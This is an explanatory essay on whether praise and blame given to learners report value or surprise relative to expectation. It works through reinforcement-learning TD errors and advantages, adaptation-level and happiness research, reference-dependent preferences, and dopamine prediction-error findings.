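# Does human feedback report value, or surprise relative to expectation?

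## What a "good" or "bad" could be measuring

Evaluative feedback is a positive or negative signal about behaviour that has just taken place, such as praise, a scolding, a treat, a thumbs-up or a mark out of ten. It differs from a demonstration, which shows how to do the task, and from an instruction, which names the action to take. People give evaluative feedback to children, pets and colleagues, and for about 25 years they have also given it to robots and computer programs that change their behaviour in response. The person who gives the feedback is the trainer, and the child, dog or program that adjusts is the learner.

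Suppose a parent looks over a page of sums with three mistakes and says "good". The parent may mean that three mistakes is good by some fixed standard, or that this page is better than last week's, which had nine. On the first reading the parent is reporting a value, and on the second, a difference between this page and whatever the parent is comparing it with. If an older sister who never makes mistakes turned in the same page, the parent might frown, which is much easier to explain on the second reading.

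*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) divides feedback into absolute, which is about one piece of behaviour, and relative, which explicitly compares several. It classes a plain good-or-bad judgment as absolute, but briefly notes that when a person watches one attempt after another, all feedback could count as relative to the earlier attempts. The problem is more or less whether a "good" rates the attempt itself or compares it with what came before.

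A child can often tell from tone and context what a "good" or "bad" means, but a computer program gets a number, and its designer has to decide beforehand what that number stands for. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) lists correct interpretation among the main challenges for machines that learn from human feedback. It describes systems that treat the signal as a reward, as a long-run value, or as a comparison with the learner's current behaviour. We need some terms to see how much these interpretations differ.

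### Reward, value and the prediction error

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of learners that use trial and error to get better at collecting a numerical reward. At each step the learner is in a situation s (textbooks say "state") and takes an action a. Its current policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. The learner then receives a reward r and enters a new situation s′. The return is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour, usually with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later counts as 8.1.

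Reward is immediate and often uninformative. A chess program that gets 1 for a win and 0 for everything else gets no reward for a brilliant move in the middle of the game. So most methods work with value, which takes future reward into account. V(s) is the return the learner can expect from situation s if it follows its policy. Q(s,a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and follows its policy after that. In chess, the V of a position is the average of the Qs of the possible moves, weighted by how often the policy picks each one. Both V and Q depend on the policy. For example, a sharp attacking position has a higher value for a grandmaster than for a beginner who will mishandle the attack.

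A dog going from the back door to its bowl can go straight through the flower bed (bad, with a value of 2), take a long detour round the lawn (alright, 6), or follow a short clean path along the wall (good, 10). These values are invented, and they assume that the dog gets the whole payoff at the bowl, with no discounting, and always finishes the route it starts. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) used a similar set-up with a virtual dog to study how people train.

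Suppose this dog nearly always goes through the flower bed, so that V at the back door is about 2. Today it sets off round the lawn. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, of a single step is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the old forecast, and r + γV(s′) is the forecast one step later, which combines the reward just received with the value of the learner's new position. The error δ is positive if the step went better than forecast and negative if it went worse. On the dog's first step no reward has arrived, the detour is worth 6 and the forecast was 2, so δ = 0 + 6 − 2 = +4. On the next step δ = 0 + 6 − 6 = 0, and it stays at zero through the last step, when the dog collects 6 at the bowl and expects nothing more (6 + 0 − 6 = 0). Neuroscientists have matched much the same pattern, with all of the surprise on the first step, to the firing of dopamine neurons.

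The timing of praise therefore depends on what the trainer is reporting. A trainer who reports surprise would praise the dog as it turns towards the lawn and then go quiet. A trainer who reports value would sound equally pleased all the way round, and one who reports reward in the technical sense would say nothing until the dog reached the bowl.

The advantage of an action compares it with the policy's own average in the same situation:

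A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

For the detour this is 6 − 2 = +4, the same number as the first TD error, and that is no accident. If V is the true value function of the policy, then averaging over everything that can follow action a gives

average δ = average of [r + γV(s′)] − V(s)

= Q(s,a) − V(s) = A(s,a)

because Q(s,a) just is the average of the reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, writes the same identity in one line: the advantage is the expected TD error for a given situation and action. Practical algorithms lean on it. In actor-critic methods one component (the actor) chooses actions while another (the critic) estimates V. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) explains for one popular family of them, the TD error stands in for an advantage that nobody has computed directly.

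The identity holds only on average, though, and a trainer sees single runs. Suppose the detour is worth 6 on average because the dog gets 3 half the time, when there is a cat on the lawn, and 9 otherwise. The flower-bed dog's total surprise over the trip is then either +1 or +7, and the advantage is the mean of the two, +4. A trainer who cheers the 9 and shrugs at the 3 is reporting a prediction error, while one who responds to the 3 with "right idea, bad luck" is reporting something closer to an advantage.

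The identity also requires V to be correct. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) states that the TD error is an unbiased estimate of the advantage when the value function is correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the trade-off when it is not. Waiting for the full return and subtracting V gives an estimate with low bias that varies a great deal from run to run, while the one-step error is steadier but biased whenever V is inaccurate. If someone wrongly believes that the flower-bed dog's prospects at the back door are worth 5, the first turn round the lawn gives a TD error of +1 when the true advantage is +4, and watching more such turns will not remove this bias unless the belief changes.

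In everyday use, "surprise" covers both good and bad events, such as a birthday party or a burglary. The TD error and the advantage have a sign, positive when an outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse. If a usually bad dog and a usually good dog both take the detour, the errors are +4 and −4. The unsigned surprise is the same, but a trainer would want to respond in opposite ways. Some learning programs use unsigned surprise, mostly to encourage exploration. Gershman points out that an agent drawn to surprises of both signs may spend much of its time in unpleasant places. Because praise and blame have a direction, "surprise" from here on means the signed kind.

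### Whose expectation?

The V in these formulas is the value of the learner's actual policy, which a trainer cannot see. MacGlashan and colleagues, who propose that human feedback behaves like an advantage, concede that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner to supply an exact one. In practice, the trainer estimates the policy from the actions they observe and relies on their own forecast of what is about to happen, which can be wrong. A trainer who has been told that a dog is hopeless, when it actually takes the detour every day, may well give +4 to a routine run.

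Descriptions of the proposal differ on whether the baseline is the forecast or the habit. *APPLE* (2021), which presents a robot-navigation system that learns from human scores, describes a comparison with "what the human currently expects the agent to do", while Zhang and colleagues describe a comparison with the agent's current policy. The difference hardly matters for a trainer who has watched the agent for a long time, but it might matter a lot for one who has seen only two runs before reacting to a third.

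A stricter trainer measures against the best available behaviour. The detour then scores 6 − 10 = −4, regardless of what the dog did yesterday. The shortfall of 4 is the action's regret, which *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses to model how people choose between two recorded stretches of behaviour. No action can score above zero on this scale, so "good" has to mean something like "no fault found". *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020) interprets praise in nearly this way. Its algorithm treats positive feedback as a sign that the trainer expects the action's advantage to be zero, and as advice that holds regardless of the learner's current policy.

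The baseline could also be the level the trainer believes this particular learner can reach. The owner of a ten-week-old puppy may think the detour is the most it will manage this month, and give it 6 − 6 = 0, or a pat on the head for getting there at all. The owner of a trained sheepdog expects the wall path and gives the detour −4. Reinforcement learning has no standard symbol for this baseline, but most people who have taught someone will recognise it. In *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues start from the observation that how people teach depends on their expectations about the learner. They focus on how the teacher expects the learner to interpret the signal, which a trainer can also get wrong.

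These baselines can agree. The forecast matches the habit if the trainer is well informed and the learner is not changing quickly, although a learner is meant to change. The habit matches the best behaviour once the learner has mastered the task. The reachable level matches the best behaviour if the trainer thinks the learner can achieve it, and matches the habit if the trainer expects no further improvement. In general, all four agree only when a well-informed trainer is watching a learner that has already mastered the task and has nothing left to learn.

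### One route, three histories

Take the dog on the detour again and vary only what it usually does.

| What the signal reports about the alright route | Usually bad dog | Usually alright dog | Usually good dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its value | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Its difference from the dog's usual behaviour | +4 | 0 | −4 |
| Its difference from the best route | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Only the middle row changes, and that change is better evidence than the size of any single number. The 6 in the top row depends on where the owner puts zero. An owner who regards anything below 7 as a failure would have −1 in every column of that row and would still be reporting value. So a scolding for the detour is not by itself evidence against the value reading, but a change from scolding to praise when the dog has a worse past is.

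The top and bottom rows have the same shape, so varying the dog's habits can't separate a trainer who reports value from one who measures against the best route. That requires varying the alternatives. Closing the wall path makes the detour the best route left, so its value stays at 6 while its score against the best rises from −4 to 0. Separating the trainer's forecast from the dog's real habit takes a third manipulation, in which the dog's behaviour stays fixed and the trainer hears different accounts of it.

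Trainers may also blend the two. In work on how agents choose their goals, not on feedback, Gershman describes a weighted mixture of value and expected surprise, which amounts to subtracting only part of the baseline. With equal weights, applying this mixture to the dog gives the detour feedback of 5, 3 and 1 across the three columns. The feedback falls as the dog's habits improve, so surprise is part of it, but it never turns negative. An experimenter who found that feedback fell in this way would know that the learner's history matters to the trainer, but would still have to use the signs to guess how much of the baseline the trainer subtracts, and the signs depend on the zero point.

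Suppose the dog takes the detour with probability p and the flower bed otherwise. Then V = 2 + 4p, and the advantage of the detour is 6 − (2 + 4p) = 4(1 − p). This is close to +4 when the dog rarely takes the detour, +2 when it does so half the time, and +0.4 when it does so nine times in ten, so praise fades as the habit forms. MacGlashan and colleagues call this pattern diminishing returns and consider it convenient, because the trainer has less and less to do and never needs to announce that training is over. If the dog then discovers the wall path and adopts it, the advantage of the detour drops below zero, and the trainer scolds an action they used to praise, even though their preferences haven't changed.

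The usual-behaviour reading has one implausible consequence. A dog that always goes through the flower bed scores 2 − 2 = 0 for doing so, and a dog that always takes the wall path scores 10 − 10 = 0, so even a complete record of the feedback would not distinguish them. Yet most owners of the first dog would surely go on shouting, either because they never fully come to expect the habit or because they judge the dog against a fixed standard as well as their changing expectation. Fading praise for habitual good behaviour is easier to believe than fading blame for habitual bad behaviour.

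The value of an action also depends on what the dog is assumed to do next. Suppose a dog sets off correctly along the wall but always jumps into the flower bed halfway. Its first turn is worth about 2 under its own policy, but 10 under the policy the owner would like it to have. *APPLE* and Zhang and colleagues both describe TAMER, an influential early system, as interpreting feedback in the second way, as the value of an action assuming the learner behaves as the trainer wishes from then on. An owner who says "good dog" at the first turn, knowing the dog will jump into the flower bed, is giving this kind of feedback.

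### What a learner should do with the number

If the signal is a reward, the learner should try to collect as much of it as possible over time. Reinforcement learning programs do this by default, and it works if the trainer gives a fixed reward for each action. It fails if the trainer is reporting surprise. Once a dog has settled on a path, it receives zero per run whether that path follows the wall or crosses the flower bed, so a dog trying to maximise the signal has no reason to prefer either. Gershman derives the same property for an agent that maximises expected prediction error, which stops seeking out states it already knows to be good once its value estimates are perfect. He wants this because it makes the agent look for new goals, but the dog's owner does not. And if the owner praises recoveries more warmly than they scold lapses, a dog that alternates between the flower bed and the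 detour will collect more reward than one that has mastered the wall path. MacGlashan and colleagues note that earlier researchers who treated human feedback as reward often ran into cycles of positive reward that led to unintended behaviour.

If the signal is an advantage, the learner has no total to maximise. It makes the action it just took more likely after a positive signal and less likely after a negative one, in proportion to the signal's size. The trainer compares each action with the current policy, so old signals become outdated as the policy changes. A program that pooled all its signals for the detour would average the early +4s with the late −4s and might rate the detour as neutral.

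MacGlashan and colleagues show that this kind of update improves the policy on average when the feedback equals Q minus any baseline that does not depend on the action. For example, an owner who measures against the wall path gives a usually bad dog −8 for the flower bed and −4 for the detour. Both scores are negative, but the dog still drifts towards the detour because the flower bed scores lower. But the baseline must be the same for every action in a given situation at a given stage of training. People who comment only when something strikes them, or who judge a clumsy attempt by one standard and a lazy attempt by another, may not meet that requirement.

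Finally, the signal could be evidence about what the trainer wants. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* compares a teacher who expects the learner to maximise reward with a teacher who expects the learner to take feedback as a comment on the action. It reports two experiments, one on isolated actions and one on learning over time, that favour the second model of the teacher. On this view, a "good" for the detour is a clue to the policy the trainer has in mind, and the learner should use it to work out the route rather than try to earn more "good"s.

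How much the learner can infer from the clue again depends on the baseline. A learner that takes "good" to mean "this is the right route" will settle on the detour, even though the trainer only meant that it was better than the flower bed. A learner that knows the trainer is comparing it with its own usual behaviour can recover the whole ranking from two signals that seem contradictory. Praise for the detour when the dog usually runs through the flower bed shows that the detour is better than the flower bed, and a scolding for the detour once the dog usually takes the wall path shows that the wall path is better still.

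## Adaptation and reference points, from the 1940s

Psychologists knew that ratings shift with recent experience long before anyone used human feedback to train computer programs. Harry Helson, an American psychologist who studied perception, built a theory on this in the late 1940s. In a typical experiment, a participant lifts a series of small weights and calls each one light, medium or heavy. If the participant also has to lift a much heavier weight between trials, the weights in the series start to feel lighter, and the participant can end up calling a weight "light" that they used to call "heavy".

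Helson proposed that people compare each stimulus with an internal neutral point, the adaptation level (AL). It is a weighted geometric mean of the stimuli under judgment (S), the background or anchor (B) and the residue of earlier experience (R):

AL = S^p × B^q × R^r

The exponents add up to 1. Suppose the series averages 200 grams and has an exponent of 0.75, the anchor weighs 800 grams and has an exponent of 0.25, and earlier experience is left out. The adaptation level is then 200^0.75 × 800^0.25, or about 283 grams. A 250-gram weight is above the neutral point before the anchor appears and below it afterwards.

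Helson's baseline in this formula is past experience, not what the participant expects next. The formula therefore predicts that a heavy weight will feel just as heavy whether or not the participant expected it.

Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied the idea to happiness in 1971, in *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society*. If people judge their lives against an adaptation level, better circumstances gradually raise that level and the pleasure wears off. They called this the hedonic treadmill. (One possible reason people work this way is that a shifting standard can help an agent learn, as *The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) found in simulations.) Taken strictly, the theory leaves no room for lasting gains, and Replication Index (2026) objects that it cannot explain couples who live happily together for 50 years.

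### Lottery winners and accident victims

Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman tested the theory in *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978). They interviewed 22 people who had won at least $50,000 in the Illinois state lottery, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and 22 controls. Everyone used scales from 0 to 5 to rate their past and present happiness and the pleasure they took in ordinary activities such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend.

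| Average rating | Lottery winners | Controls | Accident victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness now | 4.00 | 3.82 | 2.96 |
| Happiness in the past | 3.77 | 3.32 | 4.41 |
| Everyday pleasures | 3.33 | 3.82 | 3.48 |

The winners were not significantly happier than the controls, and they enjoyed everyday things less, as the theory predicts if a big win had raised their adaptation level. The accident victims fit the theory badly, because they were nearly a point less happy than the controls. Brickman and his colleagues wrote that the accident results looked less supportive of adaptation, but people often misquote the study on this, as Prati and Senik (2026) point out in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*.

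The lottery result is shaky too. Kim and Oswald (2020), in *Happy lottery winners and LT bias*, note that 32% of the winners had no educational qualifications, against 18% of the controls, and that nobody adjusted for such differences. The groups were also small. If the answers in each group had a standard deviation of one point, the 95% confidence interval for the winners' advantage would run from about −0.4 to +0.8, so the study could easily have missed a substantial benefit. Nobody knows how happy either group was beforehand.

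### Adaptation in panel studies

Panel studies deal with that last problem by asking the same people every year. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008), Clark, Diener and colleagues used two decades of West German data, with about 130,000 yearly answers on a scale from 0 to 10. For six life events, they estimated how far people's satisfaction was from their own usual level in each year before and after the event, adjusting for things like income and health. If people adapt completely, the differences in later years should be about zero.

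Marriage raised men's scores by 0.31 points in the first year, 0.12 in the second and roughly nothing after that. Widowhood lowered scores for both sexes by about a point in the first year, but by only 0.2 to 0.3 in the second. Unemployment lowered men's scores by 0.76 points in the first year, 0.85 in the fifth, and still 0.52 after five years or more. Clark and colleagues concluded that people adapt fully to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and layoff, but that men barely adapt to unemployment. Women showed some recovery after four years, although very few women in the data stayed unemployed that long.

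A baseline that drifts towards present circumstances at one fixed speed cannot produce both the widowhood curve and the unemployment curve. Unemployment may keep bringing new disappointments, such as rejection letters, so low ratings could still reflect unpleasant surprises. Yearly ratings can't settle this, but they do show that people react before the event. Men who would marry within the year were already 0.32 points above their usual level, slightly more than in the first year of marriage itself. This looks like a response to the prospect of marriage, though being engaged is also enjoyable in itself.

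Researchers also disagree about which events people adapt to. *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2007) counts divorce, the death of a spouse, unemployment and disability among the events with lasting effects. Part of the disagreement comes from statistical method, since earlier work on the same German panel found only partial adaptation to divorce. For disability, *Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2007) estimates that people recover 30% to 50% of the initial loss in well-being, depending on how severe the disability is.

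The measured effect of a life event also depends on the kind of question people are asked. Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012), in *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, pooled 188 publications with 65,911 participants and found that most events have stronger and more consistent effects on how people judge their lives than on how they feel from day to day.

*Hedonic Adaptation to Treatment* comes closest to showing the hedonic treadmill directly. It followed adults in Uganda with leg disabilities who received orthotic equipment. They could move better and were more satisfied for the first few months, but after a year their satisfaction was back where it had been. The study also measured the baseline behind these ratings, which few studies of adaptation do. Participants' aspirations, including the income they considered sufficient, had changed over the same period.

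Later lottery studies mostly disagree with the 1978 result. Kim and Oswald argue that many of them didn't account for the cost of the tickets, which matters because a person who spends $1,000 to win $1,000 has gained nothing. Among 5,626 older Singaporeans, they found no detectable link between larger wins and life satisfaction until they adjusted for spending on tickets. The link then became positive and statistically significant, but it was very small. They estimate that a win ten times larger goes with life satisfaction less than a hundredth of a point higher on a five-point scale.

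Swedish data on much bigger prizes are more persuasive. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) found that large winners were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, with smaller effects on happiness. The World Database of Happiness entry *Study Oswald & Winkelmann (2008)* summarises a German sample of 198 winners, in which people with larger wins were slightly less satisfied for two years and more satisfied in the third. On a hedonic treadmill, satisfaction would instead rise first and then fade.

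People seem to subtract part of the baseline when they rate their own lives, and how much they subtract depends on the event.

### Gains and losses from a reference point

Economists came to a similar idea by studying gambles. Standard theory assigned a value to a person's final wealth. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, two psychologists, argued in *Prospect Theory* (1979) that people instead value changes from a reference point, usually what they have now but sometimes what they expect or aspire to. If x is the outcome minus the reference point, the version in their *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) is

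v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion, since it makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. The exponent below 1 represents diminishing sensitivity, meaning each additional euro matters a little less. Kahneman and Tversky estimated both numbers from students' choices between monetary gambles.

Suppose a worker gets a €600 bonus. If her reference point is €200, she has gained €400, which has a value of 400^0.88, or about 195. If her reference point is €1,000, she has lost €400, which has a value of −2.25 × 195, or about −439. A gain of €800 would have a value of about 359, less than twice that of the €400 gain.

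The theory was very successful at explaining choices, and engineers have since built training losses for language models on it. As a theory of feedback, however, it has the same gap that the two dogs example showed earlier. A worker who always gets €200 and one who always gets €1,000 both score zero. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that, strictly speaking, value should depend on the starting position as well as the change, but left out the starting position as an approximation.

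Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin put the missing part back in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006). They also gave a specific answer to where the reference point comes from, namely what the person recently expected. The utility of an outcome c, given a reference point r, is

u(c | r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

Here m(c) is the outcome's utility regardless of expectations, and μ turns the difference from the expected outcome into a feeling of gain or loss. If the person thought several outcomes were possible, the model compares the actual outcome with each of them and weights each comparison by the probability the person expected.

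Their model is about consumption, but an owner's feedback to a dog could have the same form. If each gain counts for half its size and each loss for its full size, the detour, with a value of 6, gets 6 + 2 = 8 from an owner who expected the flower bed (2), 6 from an owner who expected the detour, and 6 − 4 = 2 from an owner who expected the wall path (10). The feedback depends on the dog's history, as the surprise reading requires. But a dog that always runs through the flower bed now gets 2 and a dog that always takes the wall path gets 10, so their records no longer look the same. An owner who sets the zero point at 5 would keep scolding the first dog indefinitely.

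Even without the extra term for value, this is not quite an advantage. If the owner expects 6 from the detour with the cat, which gives 3 half the time and 9 otherwise, the bad runs get feedback of 3 − 3 = 0 and the good runs get 9 + 1.5 = 10.5, for an average of 5.25. A route that reliably gives 6 gets 6. A learner following this feedback would avoid the cat, even though the owner values both routes equally on average.

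### Is the reference point an expectation?

If expectations set the reference point, then changing expectations alone should change behaviour. Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*. Their 120 participants counted zeros in tables for as long as they liked. A random draw at the end decided whether they received the money they had earned or a fixed sum. The fixed sum was €3 for some participants and €7 for others, and each knew from the start which applied to them. Someone who cares only about money should ignore the fixed sum, because counting more doesn't change it. But participants with the €7 sum worked until they had earned about €9.20 on average, compared with about €7.40 for those with the €3 sum. Many stopped exactly at the fixed sum, where both results of the draw paid the same and neither would feel like a loss.

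Ericson and Fuster (2011), in *Expectations as Endowments*, gave people a mug and told them how likely they were to be allowed to swap it for a pen. Of those with a 10% chance, who expected to go home with the mug, 77% preferred to keep it, compared with 43% of those with a 90% chance. The experiment had only 45 participants.

Outside the laboratory, Card and Dahl's *Family Violence and Football* (2011) compared police reports from American football Sundays with the betting odds. When the home team lost a game it was expected to win, men's violence against their partners at home rose by about 10%. Losses in games expected to be close had little effect, as did unexpected wins. This is strong evidence that a bad result hurts more when people expected a good one, and the difference between unexpected losses and unexpected wins resembles loss aversion.

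The laboratory evidence has held up less well. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Replicability of Laboratory Experiments in Economics*, repeated 18 experiments and got a significant effect in the original direction in 11. The seven failures included the counting experiment and a second experiment by Ericson and Fuster on how much money people would accept instead of a mug, although the mug result only just missed the significance threshold. Gneezy, Goette and colleagues (2017), in *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence*, varied the counting task and found changes in effort that the Kőszegi–Rabin model does not predict. Heffetz and List (2014), in *Is the Endowment Effect an Expectations Effect?*, separated being assigned an item from expecting to keep it. They found that assignment affected what people chose, but expectation alone had no clear effect.

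One possible explanation is that a stated probability does not immediately become a reference point. Heffetz (2021), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs over Probabilities?*, suggests that beliefs have to "sink in" first, and reports experiments in which they matter more once people have had experience with them. If that's right, telling a trainer that a dog is usually bad may shift the trainer's reference point much less than letting the trainer watch ten bad runs. An experiment that set expectations only through its instructions could then find no effect, and researchers could wrongly conclude that trainers ignore expectations. Football fans, by contrast, have had all season to form their expectations. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, describe how mood in the laboratory also seems to follow outcomes relative to expectations.

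### Rating services and other people

A trainer judges someone else's behaviour, not their own salary or possessions. Marketing researchers have studied a closer case, customers rating a service, since the 1970s, because companies want to know what a satisfaction score means. In the disconfirmation model, which Richard Oliver set out in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980), satisfaction depends on what the customer expected and how far the service exceeded or fell short of it. Oliver took the role of expectations in the model from Helson.

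Much of the support comes from surveys that ask customers whether a service was better than expected and then correlate the answers with their satisfaction. A happy customer is likely to tick "better than expected" anyway, which weakens this evidence. Churchill and Surprenant (1982), in *An Investigation into the Determinants of Customer Satisfaction*, avoided part of the problem by manipulating both expectations and quality. Expectations, quality and the gap between them all affected satisfaction with a houseplant, but only quality affected satisfaction with a video disc player. So the same kind of rating can mostly reflect surprise for one product and entirely reflect value for another, and nobody has a good rule for predicting which.

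People also adjust their standards to whoever they are judging. *Are They Really That Happy?* (Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment by Biernat, Manis and Nelson in which participants compared men and women from limited information. Participants guessed that the women earned fewer dollars than the men, yet described the women as more financially successful, presumably because they meant successful for a woman, which was a lower standard. That standard did not affect their answers in dollars.

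The previous case can also affect a judgment. Bhargava and Fisman (2014), in *Contrast Effects in Sequential Decisions*, found that men at speed-dating events were less likely to want to see a woman again if the woman just before her had been more attractive. A trainer might show the same contrast effect and rate a decent run lower because it followed a brilliant one. But Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic Medals as Fruits of Comparison?*, found that gymnasts at the 2004 Olympics scored higher when the previous gymnast had done well. So even when the previous case affects a rating, the rating doesn't always measure the difference between the two cases.

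Finally, raters fit their scale to the range of cases they have in mind. Prati and Senik describe an experiment by van Praag and colleagues in which people matched ages to five labels from "young" to "old". The participants divided the human lifespan into five equal stretches of about 15 years. Someone who has only seen bad dogs might likewise spread the whole scale from "terrible" to "excellent" over routes an experienced owner would call bad.

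### A faded feeling or a stricter scale

Return to the Ugandan patients, whose satisfaction went up and came back down. They may have stopped enjoying their new mobility. Or they may have enjoyed it as much as ever but started to demand more from a life before calling it an 8. Prati and Senik write the two possibilities as

reported satisfaction = f(h(c, c̄)) (the treadmill)

reported satisfaction = f(h(c), c̄) (rescaling)

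Here c is circumstances, c̄ is aspirations, h is the feeling, and f is how a person turns the feeling into a number. Aspirations change the feeling itself under the treadmill explanation, but only the number under rescaling. Both can produce identical reports, and Prati and Senik say that no study has definitively separated the two.

Rescaling can either shift the scale or stretch it. If the whole scale shifts up by 2 points, a feeling that used to get an 8 now gets a 6. If the scale stretches by 10%, because the best imaginable life has improved while the worst has stayed the same, the 8 becomes 8/1.1, or about 7.3. Fabian, in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, distinguishes rescaling from both adaptation and a change in reference points. *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, by Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), draws on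 long interviews about how people arrive at their answers to question whether a given number keeps its meaning from year to year.

One way to check is to ask people to rate the past again. Suppose a woman gives her life a 6 this year and a 6 last year, but now says that last year was a 5. If her memory is accurate and the whole scale has shifted, last year's 6 equals today's 5, and she has become one point more satisfied. Kaiser (2021), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, applied this logic to British panel data and found that unemployment and widowhood have particularly strong effects on how people use the scale. Some of the recovery after widowhood in the German data might therefore reflect a change in how people use the scale. Prati and Senik report that correcting for rescaling turns the estimated effect of having a child from negative to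 positive.

Memory is weak evidence for this, though. The economist Richard Easterlin, who found that average happiness stays flat while countries get richer, thinks that people reconstruct their past feelings from their past circumstances. The woman may remember her old salary, find it low by today's standards, and conclude that she must have been a 5. The treadmill, combined with this kind of reconstruction, would produce exactly the same answers. The high rating that accident victims gave their past in the 1978 study could likewise reflect either an accurate memory on a new scale or nostalgia.

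To avoid relying on memory, Lacey and colleagues asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate and rank the quality of life with 25 conditions, from dandruff to quadriplegia. Patients rated and ranked their own disease higher than healthy people did, but they didn't rate the other group's disease higher, and all three groups gave the same average rating to the full list. So patients were not simply using the numbers more generously, which would have raised all their ratings without changing the order of the conditions.

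This is good evidence against a general shift in the scale, but it can't rule out a special standard that patients apply only to their own disease. It also compares different people instead of following the same ones. Patients with lung disease rated their own lives at 73 and those with diabetes at 78.5. Both ratings were below the 82.7 that healthy people gave their own lives, but above the 54 and 64 that healthy people had guessed for the two diseases.

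Another approach is to sample feelings as they occur. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) had dialysis patients and healthy people report their mood many times over a week. They found no sign that the patients were less happy. This method mostly spares people from having to sum up their lives, though they still rate each mood on a scale.

Studies of trainers can rely less on memory, because an experimenter can record the behaviour and replay it. Suppose an owner praised the detour in the first week and scolds it in the sixth. If the owner rewatches all the old recordings and still ranks the detour between the flower bed and the wall path, their preferences have not changed, only their baseline or their use of the scale. To tell which, the experimenter could mix identical detours by a usually bad dog and a usually good dog in one session.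 A general change in strictness would lower both dogs' ratings equally, whereas an expectation about each dog would make the ratings differ. The owner might still mean "good for this dog", as people did with "successful" for women, so it would also help to ask how many flowers the dog flattened.

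## Dopamine and the prediction error, from the 1990s

The Ugandan patients may have stopped enjoying their mobility or only rated it more strictly, and we can't tell which from their ratings. One way around this is to look for the comparison with expectation in the brain, before people express it as a rating. The best-known place to look is a group of neurons in the midbrain that release dopamine, a chemical messenger that affects movement, motivation and how easily the connections between other neurons change. Many of these neurons send fibres to the striatum, a region that helps to select actions.

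From the 1980s the physiologist Wolfram Schultz recorded single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task a small light came on, the monkey touched a lever, and a drop of juice followed. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on instead of after the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its resting rate when the juice was due. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) pointed out that a temporal-difference (TD) error would behave the same way.

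The dip came more than a second after the light, with no other event in between, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of the time. Each response appeared in 55% to 80% of the neurons. The neurons fired much the same burst for a piece of apple as for juice, but not for a puff of air on the hand. The burst therefore seems to signal how good an event is without identifying the event.

### The burst, the transfer and the dip

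A simple example shows how the TD error (reward plus the next moment's value, minus the present moment's value) produces these patterns. The juice is worth 10, there is no discounting, and each trial consists of the light, a wait and the juice. All values start at zero. After each error, the learner adds half of it to the value of the moment that has just passed. The value of the time before the light stays at zero because the monkey can't tell when the next trial will begin.

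| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the wait begins | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| 2 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| 3 | +2.5 | +5 | +2.5 |
| 4 | +5 | +3.75 | +1.25 |
| After long training | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| After long training, no juice | +10 | 0 | −10 |

On trial 1 nothing predicts the juice, so the error is 10 + 0 − 0 = +10, and the value of the wait rises to 5. On trial 2 the error at the juice is only 10 + 0 − 5 = +5. The wait is now worth 5 and the light is still worth 0, so there is also an error of 0 + 5 − 0 = +5 when the wait begins, which raises the value of the light to 2.5. The error moves back one step at a time until it reaches the light, where it stops because nothing predicts the light. If the juice fails to come once the wait is worth 10, the error is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10, which corresponds to the dip in dopamine activity.

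Schultz and colleagues ran a longer simulation of the same kind, with two cues and a reward 40 time steps after the second. The prediction error at the time of the reward disappeared well before one appeared at the first cue.

The arithmetic also explains an older result called blocking. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and the same food follows. The rat learns almost nothing about the sound, because the light has already raised the forecast to 10 and the error when the food arrives is zero.

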